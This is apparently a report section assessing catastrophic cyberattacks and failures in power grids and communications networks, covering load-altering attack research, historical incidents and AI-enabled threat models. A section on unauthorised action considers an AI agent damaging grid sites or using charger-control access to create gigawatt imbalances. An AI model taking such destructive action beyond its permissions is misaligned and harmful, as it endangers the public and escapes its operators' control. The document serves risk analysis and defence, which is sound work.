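They modelled frequency on a standard textbook grid with nine nodes and 315 megawatts (MW) of demand, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. When they raised demand by roughly 30 per cent, which would take about 90,000 air conditioners, protective relays disconnected every generator and the model grid shut down in under ten seconds. A rise of 10 to 20 per cent was enough to stop the grid from restarting after a blackout, because a partly restarted grid has little inertia.

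The line-overload simulations used models of Poland's grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. In the 2008 model, a 1 per cent rise in demand, equal to about 210,000 air conditioners, set off a cascade that took out 263 lines and cut off 86 per cent of demand. The same attack on the 2004 model took out one line and cut off no customers. A 10 per cent rise in the 2004 model cut off 46 per cent of demand. One possible reason for the difference is that the lines were more heavily loaded in 2008.

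Another of their results suggests that the 2008 model is too fragile. Random increases and decreases in demand, which cancelled each other out and whose sizes added up to only 80 MW, blacked out 85 per cent of demand. Those 80 MW were less than 0.4 per cent of what Poland was using, and demand in a real country shifts by that much on an ordinary day.

Huang and colleagues doubted the Polish result for a related reason. They concluded that the Polish model probably didn't meet the N-1 criterion in the first place. Operators of large grids must follow this criterion, which requires a grid to keep working after it loses any one component, such as a generator or a line. In Texas, one per cent of demand is about 700 MW, roughly a quarter of the reserve the state keeps for losing its two nuclear units.

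They then ran the attack on a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 GW of demand. The grid's operator gave them the model on condition that they didn't name it. The main difference from Soltan and colleagues' study was that they simulated the grid's protections in detail. Load shedding cut off up to 25 per cent of demand in three steps. Generators disconnected after different delays, depending on how far the frequency had strayed. Overloaded lines stayed in service for a while, as real ones do, whereas the earlier study had removed them as soon as they exceeded their rating.

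The effect of load shedding was already clear on the nine-node grid. When demand rose by 15 per cent without load shedding, every generator disconnected. With load shedding, the grid dropped 15 per cent of its demand and kept all its generators. The large grid held up too:

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 0.8 million | Frequency settles at 59.875 Hz and nothing disconnects |
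| 10% rise | 8 million | Load shedding cuts off 5% of demand, with no cascade |
| 30% rise | 24 million | Load shedding reaches its 25% limit, and parts of the grid run at different frequencies |
| 30% fall | 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects, and the frequency returns to nearly 60 Hz |

Huang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who controlled a fifth of the whole system's demand and raised demand, then lowered it. The frequency settled at 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators in the model disconnect immediately. It was still above 61.6 Hz, where they disconnect after 30 seconds, so operators would have had to bring it down quickly. An attacker might also repeat the attack until the grid ran out of customers to disconnect. Huang and colleagues estimated that this would take at least five rounds, and each round of load shedding would also disconnect some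 of the attacker's own devices.

Huang and colleagues make the stronger argument about total collapse. Soltan and colleagues had already written that they hadn't fully modelled measures such as load shedding, and that their simulated cascades might represent the worst case. They also noted that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce.

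In their reply, Huang and colleagues assume that the hacked devices are spread evenly over the grid, although an attacker might control many in one city and few elsewhere. They also assume that every protection works, but acknowledge that real blackouts have started when a badly configured relay failed to act. Load shedding on this scale would still leave a great many homes without power, since five per cent of an 82 GW system is about 4 GW.

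### Cars, batteries and attacks that follow the frequency

Later studies have tried to find out which attacks the protections don't stop. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) criticises Huang and colleagues for testing only a few scenarios, and uses statistical sampling to search for rare, harmful combinations of demand changes. Outsiders also can't repeat tests run on a confidential grid. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) avoids that problem by using an open 36-node model of the British grid.

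Many of these studies concern dynamic attacks, in which hacked devices keep changing their demand in response to the grid's live frequency. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) classes these attacks as more severe than switching devices on once. Repeated switching can make generators in one region oscillate against those in another, much as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher. But the attacker has to measure the frequency and control the devices throughout, which gives the companies that run the devices more time to notice and cut them off.

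Researchers have paid particular attention to car chargers, partly because one company may control thousands of them. According to *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026), a country's reserves may well exceed the demand that an attacker can switch, which would keep the frequency safe. Lines and transformers could still overload, because reserves balance supply and demand nationally, while the overload may be in one district. The paper proposes dividing the charging company's communication network so that an intruder in one part can't command the chargers in the others. In earlier simulations, this reduced the load shedding from the worst possible attack by up to half.

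Grid operators can also prepare for such an attack. In *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor propose setting each power plant's output so that no line overloads immediately afterward. Where that isn't possible, operators can check in advance that they could clear any overload quickly by adjusting the plants' output.

Centrii, a company that assesses cyber risk for owners of energy equipment, makes a much more alarming claim. According to Batteries International, it says an attacker who compromised 5.4 per cent of the batteries on the Texas grid, around 1,500 units, could destabilise the grid for up to 30 million people and cause $12 billion to $65 billion of damage. The size of the power imbalance alone can't explain this. For 5.4 per cent of the batteries to match the state's 2.7 GW reserve, the whole fleet would have to deliver 50 GW, compared with a peak demand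 that Huang and colleagues put at around 70 GW. If the hacked batteries all switched from full charging to full discharging, a fleet of 25 GW would be enough, but that is still very large. Centrii may be assuming repeated switching or some other weakness, though its business also depends on battery owners taking the threat seriously.

### When the grid and the network need each other

The simulations by Huang and colleagues don't include a communications network, but some protections need one. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* that the systems that restore the frequency, and some forms of load shedding, depend on messages between sites. They built a public simulator that models a grid and its communications together. Relays that act only on local readings don't depend on messages from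 other sites.

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known theory of how two networks can cause each other to fail. It uses Italy's 2003 blackout as its example. The model has two networks with the same number of nodes, which can stand for power stations and communications computers. Each node depends on one partner in the other network. The simulation removes some nodes at random. After that, a node fails if its partner has failed or if it loses its connection to the largest surviving cluster in its own network. Each round of failures can cause another, until no more nodes fail.

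If links are random and each node has k of them on average, a single network keeps a large connected cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial damage. Two coupled networks need about 2.46/k. With four links per node, a single network can lose three-quarters of its nodes before it falls apart, but the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. Near that threshold, a little more damage takes the pair abruptly from having much of the system working to having almost none.

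This model doesn't simulate the flow of electricity. Real lines mostly fail because too much power flows through them, phone masts have batteries, and a power station doesn't stop the moment it loses its data link. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared the abstract model with simulations in which power flowed through lines and operators could use the communications network to limit a cascade. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable.

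The two findings are compatible. A data link helps if operators use it to rebalance the grid and the equipment can also run without it. It is dangerous if the equipment can't run without the link, or if an intruder can use it to reach a hundred substations. For a real grid, it is therefore more useful to know how the equipment behaves when communications fail than to count the connections.

### The Lloyd's blackout

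*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, examines a worse scenario than a load-altering attack, which leaves power plants intact. In the scenario, malware called Erebos damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, removing 18 GW, about a tenth of generating capacity. The rest of the regional grid then fails, cutting power to 15 states and Washington, DC, and affecting 93 million people. Economic losses range from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, depending on the version of the scenario. In the middle version, it takes up to three days to restore half of the supply and three weeks to restore 90 per cent.

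The scenario's weak point is the step from losing a tenth of generating capacity to a total blackout. Losing a gigawatt of generation unbalances a grid about as much as adding a gigawatt of demand, and Huang and colleagues found that a sudden 10 per cent rise in demand led to 5 per cent of load being shed. The comparison isn't exact, because losing generators also removes their inertia, power flows along different lines, and the simulated grid had stronger load shedding than some others. Still, a total blackout would need something else to go wrong. The scenario is more convincing about what happens afterwards, because damaged generators take a long time to repair and operators who don't know the cause may hesitate to reconnect the rest.

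Lloyd's considered the attack technologically possible but not necessarily likely. Fortune (2015) reported a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, or an average of one such event every 200 years, which is about a 5 per cent chance in a decade. Insurers commonly use that level to test whether they could survive a disaster. There is no series of past attacks to support using the figure as a forecast.

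Cambridge later produced a British scenario in which a well-resourced attack on the distribution network in the south and east of England cuts off 9 to 13 million customers (Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2020). Attacks on the scale of those already recorded would cost far less. UK Construction Media reports estimates that an attack on London similar in size to the 2015 attack on Ukraine would cause between £20.6 million in lost output, if four substations failed, and £111.4 million, if fourteen failed.

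### What $100 billion of damage would require

Matthew van der Merwe wrote *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* in July 2026 for the *Threat Modeling* series of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. He says this is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

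The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 customers for around three hours. A customer is usually a household, so assuming 2.5 people in each, Ukraine lost about 1.7 million person-hours of power. A hundred million people without power for a week would lose 16.8 billion person-hours, about 10,000 times as much. OT Security Notes (2026) gives the length of the Ukrainian outages as one to six hours, which puts the ratio between about 5,000 and 30,000. The estimate of "four orders of magnitude" is therefore reasonable.

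The cost of the blackout is less certain. Van der Merwe's figures work out to $1,000 for each person who goes without power for a week. Americans use roughly 12 megawatt-hours of electricity per person each year, so a week-long blackout affecting 100 million of them would cut off about 23 million megawatt-hours. At Stix and colleagues' low estimate of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the damage would be $230 billion, and an attacker could reach $100 billion by cutting off about 43 million people. A blackout of that size would still be thousands of times larger than what happened in Ukraine.

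Van der Merwe considers two ways to cause such a blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading failure and then keep the grid from recovering. He finds that the obstacle to both is the operational capacity needed to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step.

Because equipment differs from site to site and crews repair what they can, the attacker has to prepare many separate intrusions. It has to keep them all hidden until the chosen moment, because a single discovery could alert every other company. If defenders had a 2 per cent chance of discovering each intrusion, independently of the others, the chance of all staying hidden would be 82 per cent for ten intrusions and only 13 per cent for a hundred.

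Van der Merwe thinks an attack that did $10 billion of damage would be qualitatively easier. If damage were proportional to the total hours people spent without power, ten million people would have to lose power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. The first blackout could happen within one region, so the attacker would have fewer companies to break into. In the second, the attacker might not have to fight off repair crews, since restarting a grid can take about that long anyway. He suggests that attacks of this size may be a better guide to when AI developers should introduce extra safeguards.

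He thinks the $100 billion attack is a poor reason to adopt expensive safeguards specifically against it. An AI system that enabled people with modest skills to carry it out would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to do it without AI, but the prospect of retaliation seems to restrain them outside an active conflict. His argument about states is plausible, but it depends on their continuing to fear retaliation.

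### Would AI remove the shortage of people?

If coordination is the main obstacle, AI agents could reduce it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper (Sulmeyer, 2026), argues much as Bahrami and colleagues do that AI will ease the shortage of experts that has helped keep cyberattacks from having broad and lasting effects. Just Security points out that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the attackers used up their initial resources, whereas autonomous agents could attack targets across a whole sector at once without supervision.

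The extra labour that AI agents could supply is the best reason to expect van der Merwe's obstacle to shrink, but it solves only part of the problem. An attacker also needs accurate information about each site and usually can't rehearse on the actual equipment. Copies of one agent may all make the same mistake, and each copy gives defenders another chance to detect the attack. AI is therefore likely to help with finding and entering targets sooner than with producing the same physical effect at all of them.

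### What carries over to a machine acting on its own

Van der Merwe's report is about hijacking, in which people misuse AI, but its damage estimate and much of its physical analysis also apply to unauthorised action. An agent that nobody had instructed would face the same reserves, load shedding and repair crews, and would still have to affect dozens of sites to black out 100 million people for a week.

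The parts about motive don't carry over to AI agents. Retaliation restrains governments, and the difficulty of recruiting experts limits criminals, but we can't infer much about an AI agent from either. Access may differ too, because an agent that an operator has already connected to its equipment doesn't need to break in. An agent might cut off one utility's customers through carelessness during some other task. But a coordinated campaign against many companies takes sustained effort, and it is much harder to imagine an agent damaging a hundred sites and obstructing the repairs without a goal that required it.

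The exception is equipment that many customers share. An agent that managed charging for a large company might have permission to control hundreds of thousands of cars from one server. It could then create an imbalance of several gigawatts without coordinating anything. In the model Huang and colleagues used, an imbalance of that size leads at worst to load shedding, and the company could prevent a repeat by disconnecting the server.

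## Attacks and accidents that have hit power grids

Hackers have rarely cut off the public's electricity, and the best-documented cases, both in Ukraine, lasted only hours. Accidents have blacked out whole countries.

### Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computer systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews by a US government team, several people remotely opened circuit breakers at all three companies within half an hour. They then erased company computers and disabled equipment at substations, apparently to slow the repairs. The US government blames Russian state hackers.

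The fullest public analysis of the attack is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's security centre, and SANS, a training institute. The attackers cut the power by using the electricity companies' own control systems, much as an operator would, after preparing for what may have been six months or more. They had also planted malicious software, but it couldn't have caused the outage by itself. The companies switched to manual operation and restored supply within hours, though two months later they were still running under constraints. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

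The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a substation outside Kyiv. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* reports a loss of 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's nighttime use. Engineers again switched to manual operation and had restored full power after 75 minutes.

Some accounts give this attack roughly the same customer count as the first. *Ukrenergo Kyiv Power Outage (2016)*, a page by the security vendor BlastWave, puts it at about 234,000. But C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) and UNIAN's *Ukraine power cut was cyberattack* both give 225,000 as the figure for 2015, and UNIAN describes the 2016 outage only by its share of Kyiv's consumption. Someone probably carried the 2015 number over to 2016. It could still be close to the truth by coincidence, since a fifth of Kyiv's nearly three million residents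 would make up about 230,000 households. Megawatts are therefore a safer measure of the 2016 outage than customer counts.

The 2016 attackers probably wanted to do much more than cut power for an hour. Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded that opening the breakers was only the first step. The attackers also tried to disable protective relays, but failed. Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher who reassessed the attack, believes they hoped to cause wider outages and destroy equipment, SecurityWeek reported.

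A larger attempt in April 2022 failed. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) reports that it could have cut off two million people and that the attackers had designed their software to hinder restoration. That October, hackers tripped breakers at a Ukrainian substation, the security company Mandiant later reported. Russia was firing missiles at the grid at the same time, and nobody has published the number of customers the hack affected. Russian bombing left 4.5 million people without power that November.

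### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms in Poland, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

At the farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that links each site to the local grid company. The company could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Its analyses indicate that the Polish grid would have remained stable at that time even if all 30 farms had stopped. Gaining access was not very difficult, because many of the damaged devices still had their factory passwords. The attackers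 automated part of the destruction with a crude program. When it failed on one device, it did not continue to the remaining devices in that part of the network.

The large plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network on and off since March, though CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that they were the same people throughout. When they tried to run software that erases data, the plant's security software blocked it, and the heating stayed on.

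The attack with the clearest physical effect became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. Operators responded quickly, so the outage was brief and no one lost heating. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. They had got in partly through a configuration error that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland and believes is widespread elsewhere.

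CERT Polska links the attackers' infrastructure to a group that security companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, which had no publicly known record of destructive attacks. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* names a different group, Sandworm, as the suspect. Western governments tie both groups to Russian intelligence services.

### A British power plant and American waterworks

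In July 2026, hackers shut down a British power plant, and staff needed four days to get it running again. *The Telegraph* reported that the hackers had links to Iran, according to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site. The British authorities have not named the plant, which ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* describes as a small gas-fired generator. The shutdown lasted far longer than the outages in Ukraine, but no customers are reported to have lost power.

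A government spokesman told *The Telegraph* that "at no point was there a risk to the wider energy system". That is easy to believe as far as the plant's output is concerned, because Britain holds reserves against the sudden loss of a far bigger station. An unnamed official called the plant "less than a rounding error" and said it was much too small to have a legal duty to report cyberattacks. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ, asked in Help Net Security whether the attackers could have moved on from the plant to other companies. Nobody has published enough about the attack to answer that.

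Around the same time, attackers hit more than 30 American water utilities. The first known case was in Minnesota on 26 July, and others followed in Michigan, Georgia, South Dakota, New Jersey and elsewhere. Some places had flooding, others lost water pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. ITPro reports that several utilities could no longer monitor their equipment and that some of it shut down. The FBI initially blamed unspecified "malicious cyber actors", while unnamed US officials pointed to Iran. The FBI advised utilities to disconnect their controllers from the public internet, restrict access and check for unauthorised changes.

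The water attacks are a reason not to rely too much on the differences between companies. The attackers interfered with physical equipment at dozens of utilities within days through one shared weakness, controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. But each town's water system is largely separate, so a failure in Minnesota puts no strain on the pumps in Georgia. An attacker who used a similar weakness against power plants would face better-guarded sites but could unbalance the grid that connects them.

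### Two blackouts without an attacker

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. A joint American and Canadian task force traced it to Ohio, where the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working in the early afternoon without alerting anyone. Over more than an hour, several high-voltage lines then touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Cutting off some customers around Cleveland in time would probably have contained the failure, but the operators saw no alarms and didn't realise what was happening. Other lines overloaded, and the failure cascaded across the region within minutes. It took at least 29 hours to restore power, according to Johansmeyer, and losses came to less than $10 billion.

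The alarm failure was a simple malfunction. The software opened no breakers, but its failure caused serious harm because people relied on it to alert them to problems.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high. Voltage, unlike frequency, varies from place to place within a connected grid. Operators control it largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and a long line that carries little power raises it.

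The official European investigation set out the causes in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Shortly after noon, operators had to damp oscillations on the grid. They succeeded, but their measures reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants ran in a fixed mode that took no account of voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spain also had large coils, called shunt reactors, for absorbing reactive power. Staff had to switch them on manually, and only 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. The collapse followed within a minute:

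1. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.
2. At 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, another 1,655 MW disconnected in other parts of Spain, again raising the voltage and causing more plants to disconnect.
3. At 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the Iberian grid lost step with the rest of Europe.
4. At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

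Spain and Portugal lost all their load, 25.6 GW and 5.9 GW respectively, according to Digital Substation. Crews restarted the grid in stages, which took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The Spanish grid operator had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by seven the next morning (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

Automatic load shedding activated but couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers corrects a falling frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. This makes the simulations by Huang and colleagues, in which load shedding rescued the grid from sudden jumps in demand, less reassuring. The grid can survive a 2 GW imbalance on most days, but on this day losing 2 GW of generation was enough to start a collapse. The panel recommends redesigning the grid's automatic defences to cope with fast changes in voltage.

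Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, as reported in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*. Part of the blackout counts as malfunction, because many generators' protection settings didn't match the requirements. Other causes were human decisions about rules, such as letting Spanish lines run at up to 435 kilovolts when Portugal's limit was 420.

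### How the phones faded

The blackout also forced phone networks to run on backup power. Portuguese base stations have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Home internet failed immediately, which pushed people onto mobile networks just as operators were switching off 5G equipment to save power.

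In Portugal, the share of mobile users with no service at all rose from under 0.1 per cent to more than 10 per cent within two hours, and passed a third that evening. These figures come from Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla. The differences between operators were large:

| Operator | Highest share of customers without service |
|---|---|
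| MEO | just over 16% |
| NOS | nearly 30% |
| Vodafone | almost 70% |
| DIGI | more than 90% |

MEO had the largest battery reserves. DIGI's customers lost service within four hours, and most didn't get it back for more than a day, even though power had returned by then. Kehoe suspects that DIGI's core network in Lisbon failed along with its masts.

Generators helped less than planned. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, told a conference of network engineers that fuel trucks couldn't fill up because petrol stations had no power, and that traffic jams blocked the roads. He estimated that mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), a news agency report on the regulator's findings, adds that people had great difficulty reaching the emergency number from landlines, but that the number worked wherever at least one mobile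 network survived.

### What long blackouts do to people

The Iberian blackout happened on a mild spring day and lasted less than 24 hours. Sizzltek wiki's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists about eight deaths. Such counts tend to miss people who died because an illness got worse. After the 2003 blackout, the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in New York City with the number expected for the time of year and estimated about 90 extra deaths.

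Cold made the Texas blackout of February 2021 much deadlier. A winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment while demand for heating soared. The grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers to prevent a total collapse, and more than 4.5 million homes lost power, some for as long as four days. The blackout ended as the weather warmed and plants came back online.

The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm:

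| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls | 9 |

Some of these people, such as the victims of road accidents, would have died even with the power on. Others, including people who ran generators or burned fuel indoors to keep warm, died because they had no electricity. BuzzFeed News analyzed total deaths in the state and estimated the toll at around 700.

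Load shedding kept the Texas grid from collapsing, which would count as a success in simulations. But utilities had planned to rotate the outages so that nobody was without power for long, and they had to cut off so many customers that they often couldn't rotate the outages. A machine or person that forced a grid into several days of load shedding in midwinter could therefore kill hundreds of people without causing a total blackout.

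Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's power lines in September 2017 and blacked out the whole island, home to more than three million people. Crews needed about 11 months to reconnect the last customers. The government first counted 64 deaths but later accepted a George Washington University estimate of 2,975 more deaths than normal between September and the following February. A Harvard survey of households estimated about 4,600, with a range from roughly 800 to 8,500, and attributed a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Patients couldn't run breathing machines, reach a doctor or phone for an ambulance. The figures don't separate the effects of the blackout from those of blocked roads, damaged homes and a lack of clean water, but they suggest that most of the harm came from the months of failed services after the storm.

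### The riots that didn't happen

Many people fear that a long blackout would lead to riots and social collapse as well as deaths. Tom Johansmeyer, who spent much of his career in insurance, looked at past blackouts to see whether that happens. There is no track record of large cyberattacks on grids, so he studied blackouts caused by hurricanes and accidents.

Hurricane Ida left more than a million households in Louisiana without power for over a week in 2021, in late-summer heat, during a pandemic and a year after another severe hurricane. More than 80 people died, some of them from the heat, but there was no unrest. There was also no unrest in New York during the 2003 blackout, when people held parties on their front steps and restaurants sold off food before it spoiled. An insurance database that covers American catastrophes since 1949 lists no unrest linked to a natural disaster.

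New York's 1977 blackout is the exception. It lasted 25 hours, and by one estimate looting and other unrest caused up to 80 per cent of the economic damage. But a similar blackout there in 1965 passed peacefully. Johansmeyer concludes that unrest depends more on existing grievances than on the size or length of the outage. He counts only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970. Earlier researchers counted 176 and 225, so the total depends heavily on what one includes.

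His evidence is good against the idea that people turn on each other as soon as the power fails, but it applies less well to a long, deliberate attack. People usually see a hurricane coming and know when it has passed, and help arrives from states that still have electricity. After a cyberattack, they may not know who did it, whether it will happen again or whether the rest of the country can help. People can also die in a blackout without any violence, as they did in Puerto Rico.

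Johansmeyer also doubts the losses estimated in the Lloyd's scenario. Its blackout affects less than twice as many people as the 2003 blackout did, but even its lowest estimated loss is more than 24 times as high. He leaves out the length of the outage, which could explain much of the difference because the Lloyd's blackout lasts for weeks in some areas. His broader point is stronger. No cyber incident of any kind has cost more than $40 billion, well short of the $100 billion that van der Merwe considered.

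### Why accidents have been so much larger

| Event | Cause | Loss of supply | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hijacking | about 225,000 customers | up to 6 hours | Manual operation |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Hijacking | 200 MW | 1¼ hours | Manual operation |
| Poland, 2025 | Hijacking | None reported | Short outage at one plant | Operators and security software |
| British plant, 2026 | Hijacking | None reported | Plant shut for 4 days | Repairs by staff |
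| North-eastern America, 2003 | Lines touching trees, alarm malfunction | about 50 million people | at least 29 hours | Gradual restart |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Failed voltage control | Nearly all of both mainlands | 12 to 16 hours | Gradual restart |
| Texas, 2021 | Extreme cold | over 4.5 million homes | up to 4 days | Warmer weather, returning plants |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | over 3 million people | up to 11 months | Rebuilding lines |

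If 50 million people in Spain and Portugal went without power for ten hours, the outage totalled 500 million person-hours, about 300 times as many as the 2015 attack caused in Ukraine. None of the events in the table was an unauthorised action by an AI agent.

Chance explains part of the difference. Grids run every hour of every year, so a rare combination of faults will eventually occur somewhere. Attackers have had far fewer tries. Johansmeyer examined a database of 873 state-linked cyber operations between 2005 and 2023 and found only eight that destroyed data or sabotaged equipment in the energy sector. An attacker must also pick a moment without knowing exactly how close the grid is to its limits, and the loss that blacked out Iberia might have gone almost unnoticed on another day.

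There is also good evidence that attacks are hard. The attackers in Kyiv failed at the most ambitious part of their plan, the April 2022 attempt failed completely, and security software stopped the attack on the large Polish plant after months of intrusion. It is mostly hard to cause a large effect and make it last. Getting in was fairly easy at the Polish farms and the American waterworks, where operators had not put basic protections in place.

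The other explanation, that the most capable attackers have held back, doesn't fit Ukraine after 2022, because Russia was openly bombing power stations and had little reason to spare them from hackers. Bombing shut down about 40 per cent of Ukraine's grid, by one estimate that Johansmeyer cites, after cyberattacks had achieved much less. Russia may have put less effort into hacking because missiles worked better, but that too suggests hacking was the weaker weapon.

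Restraint is more plausible between countries at peace. The Chinese-linked hackers that Nakasone describes haven't yet used their access to critical American systems to cause a blackout. *The Telegraph* thought the attack on the British plant probably wasn't meant to harm many civilians and might have been a demonstration. But this restraint has limits. In midwinter, someone tried to wreck the computers of a plant that heats homes for hundreds of thousands of people in Poland, a NATO country that was not at war. The same attackers could have interrupted generation at the wind and solar farms but didn't, and it isn't clear whether they chose not to or didn't know how.

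A war between the United States and China would remove much of the reason for restraint. The record in Ukraine suggests that many attacks would fail or cut power for only hours, if American utilities could send out enough people to run their equipment by hand, as the Ukrainians did.

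## Attacks and failures that have hit communications networks

Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world on 12 November 2026. The following afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, suspended departures across the country. Within days a large bank, an airline and a spy agency had computer trouble too, and many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. Ordinary faults caused the two biggest outages, and investigators have found no sign of AI involvement or an attack in either one. Both spread much like a cascading failure in a power grid.

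### How one router grounded American flights

The aviation failure began at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper line there with fibre, which required a router that lets older and newer parts of the network communicate. A technician tried to install it on 21 October and failed. He had trouble again on 13 November and forced the configuration through, not knowing that the fibre line had a fault. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that this caused "a firestorm, a flooding of signaling" on a backup copper line, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

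Older equipment on the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. Some of these attempts came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports, as well as several facilities that handle approaches, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later described a "loop of data", in which the same messages kept circulating, and such a loop can overload a network even if nobody sends anything new.

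Air traffic controllers have backup lines, but both the primary and backup lines failed intermittently, according to *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, an Associated Press report carried by WHDH. A second line protects well against a cut cable but does little against a flood of messages that reaches both lines.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and controllers brought them down safely. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) calls the result a complete shutdown, but the FAA says some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout. The failure may have been close to complete in some places. A controller in Chicago reported losing "all frequencies", according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop*.

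L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo. Technicians also turned off broadcasting on those routers and about 60 similar ones. The trouble had started around 3.30 pm Eastern time. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) reports that the FAA ordered the ground stop at 3.54 pm and lifted it at 8.15 pm, a little over four hours later. Accounts that give nearly five hours seem to count from the first signs of trouble.

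Published counts of cancelled flights range from 2,000 to 18,000. They mostly cover different periods and operators:

- The lowest count, "more than 2,000", is probably an early one. ABC News' *Nearly 5,000 flights canceled nationwide* (2026) had already passed that number by about 8 pm.
- For the whole of 13 November, the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, including 9,082 by major airlines. The tracking service FlightAware counted 9,132, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The close match with the major airlines suggests that FlightAware left out many of the smaller operators.
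- The figure of more than 18,000 covers three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Airlines kept cancelling flights over the weekend because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

The analytics company Cirium counted 26,284 flights due to depart that Friday, and airlines cancelled about a third of them. The FAA cautions that the ground stop didn't cause every cancellation.

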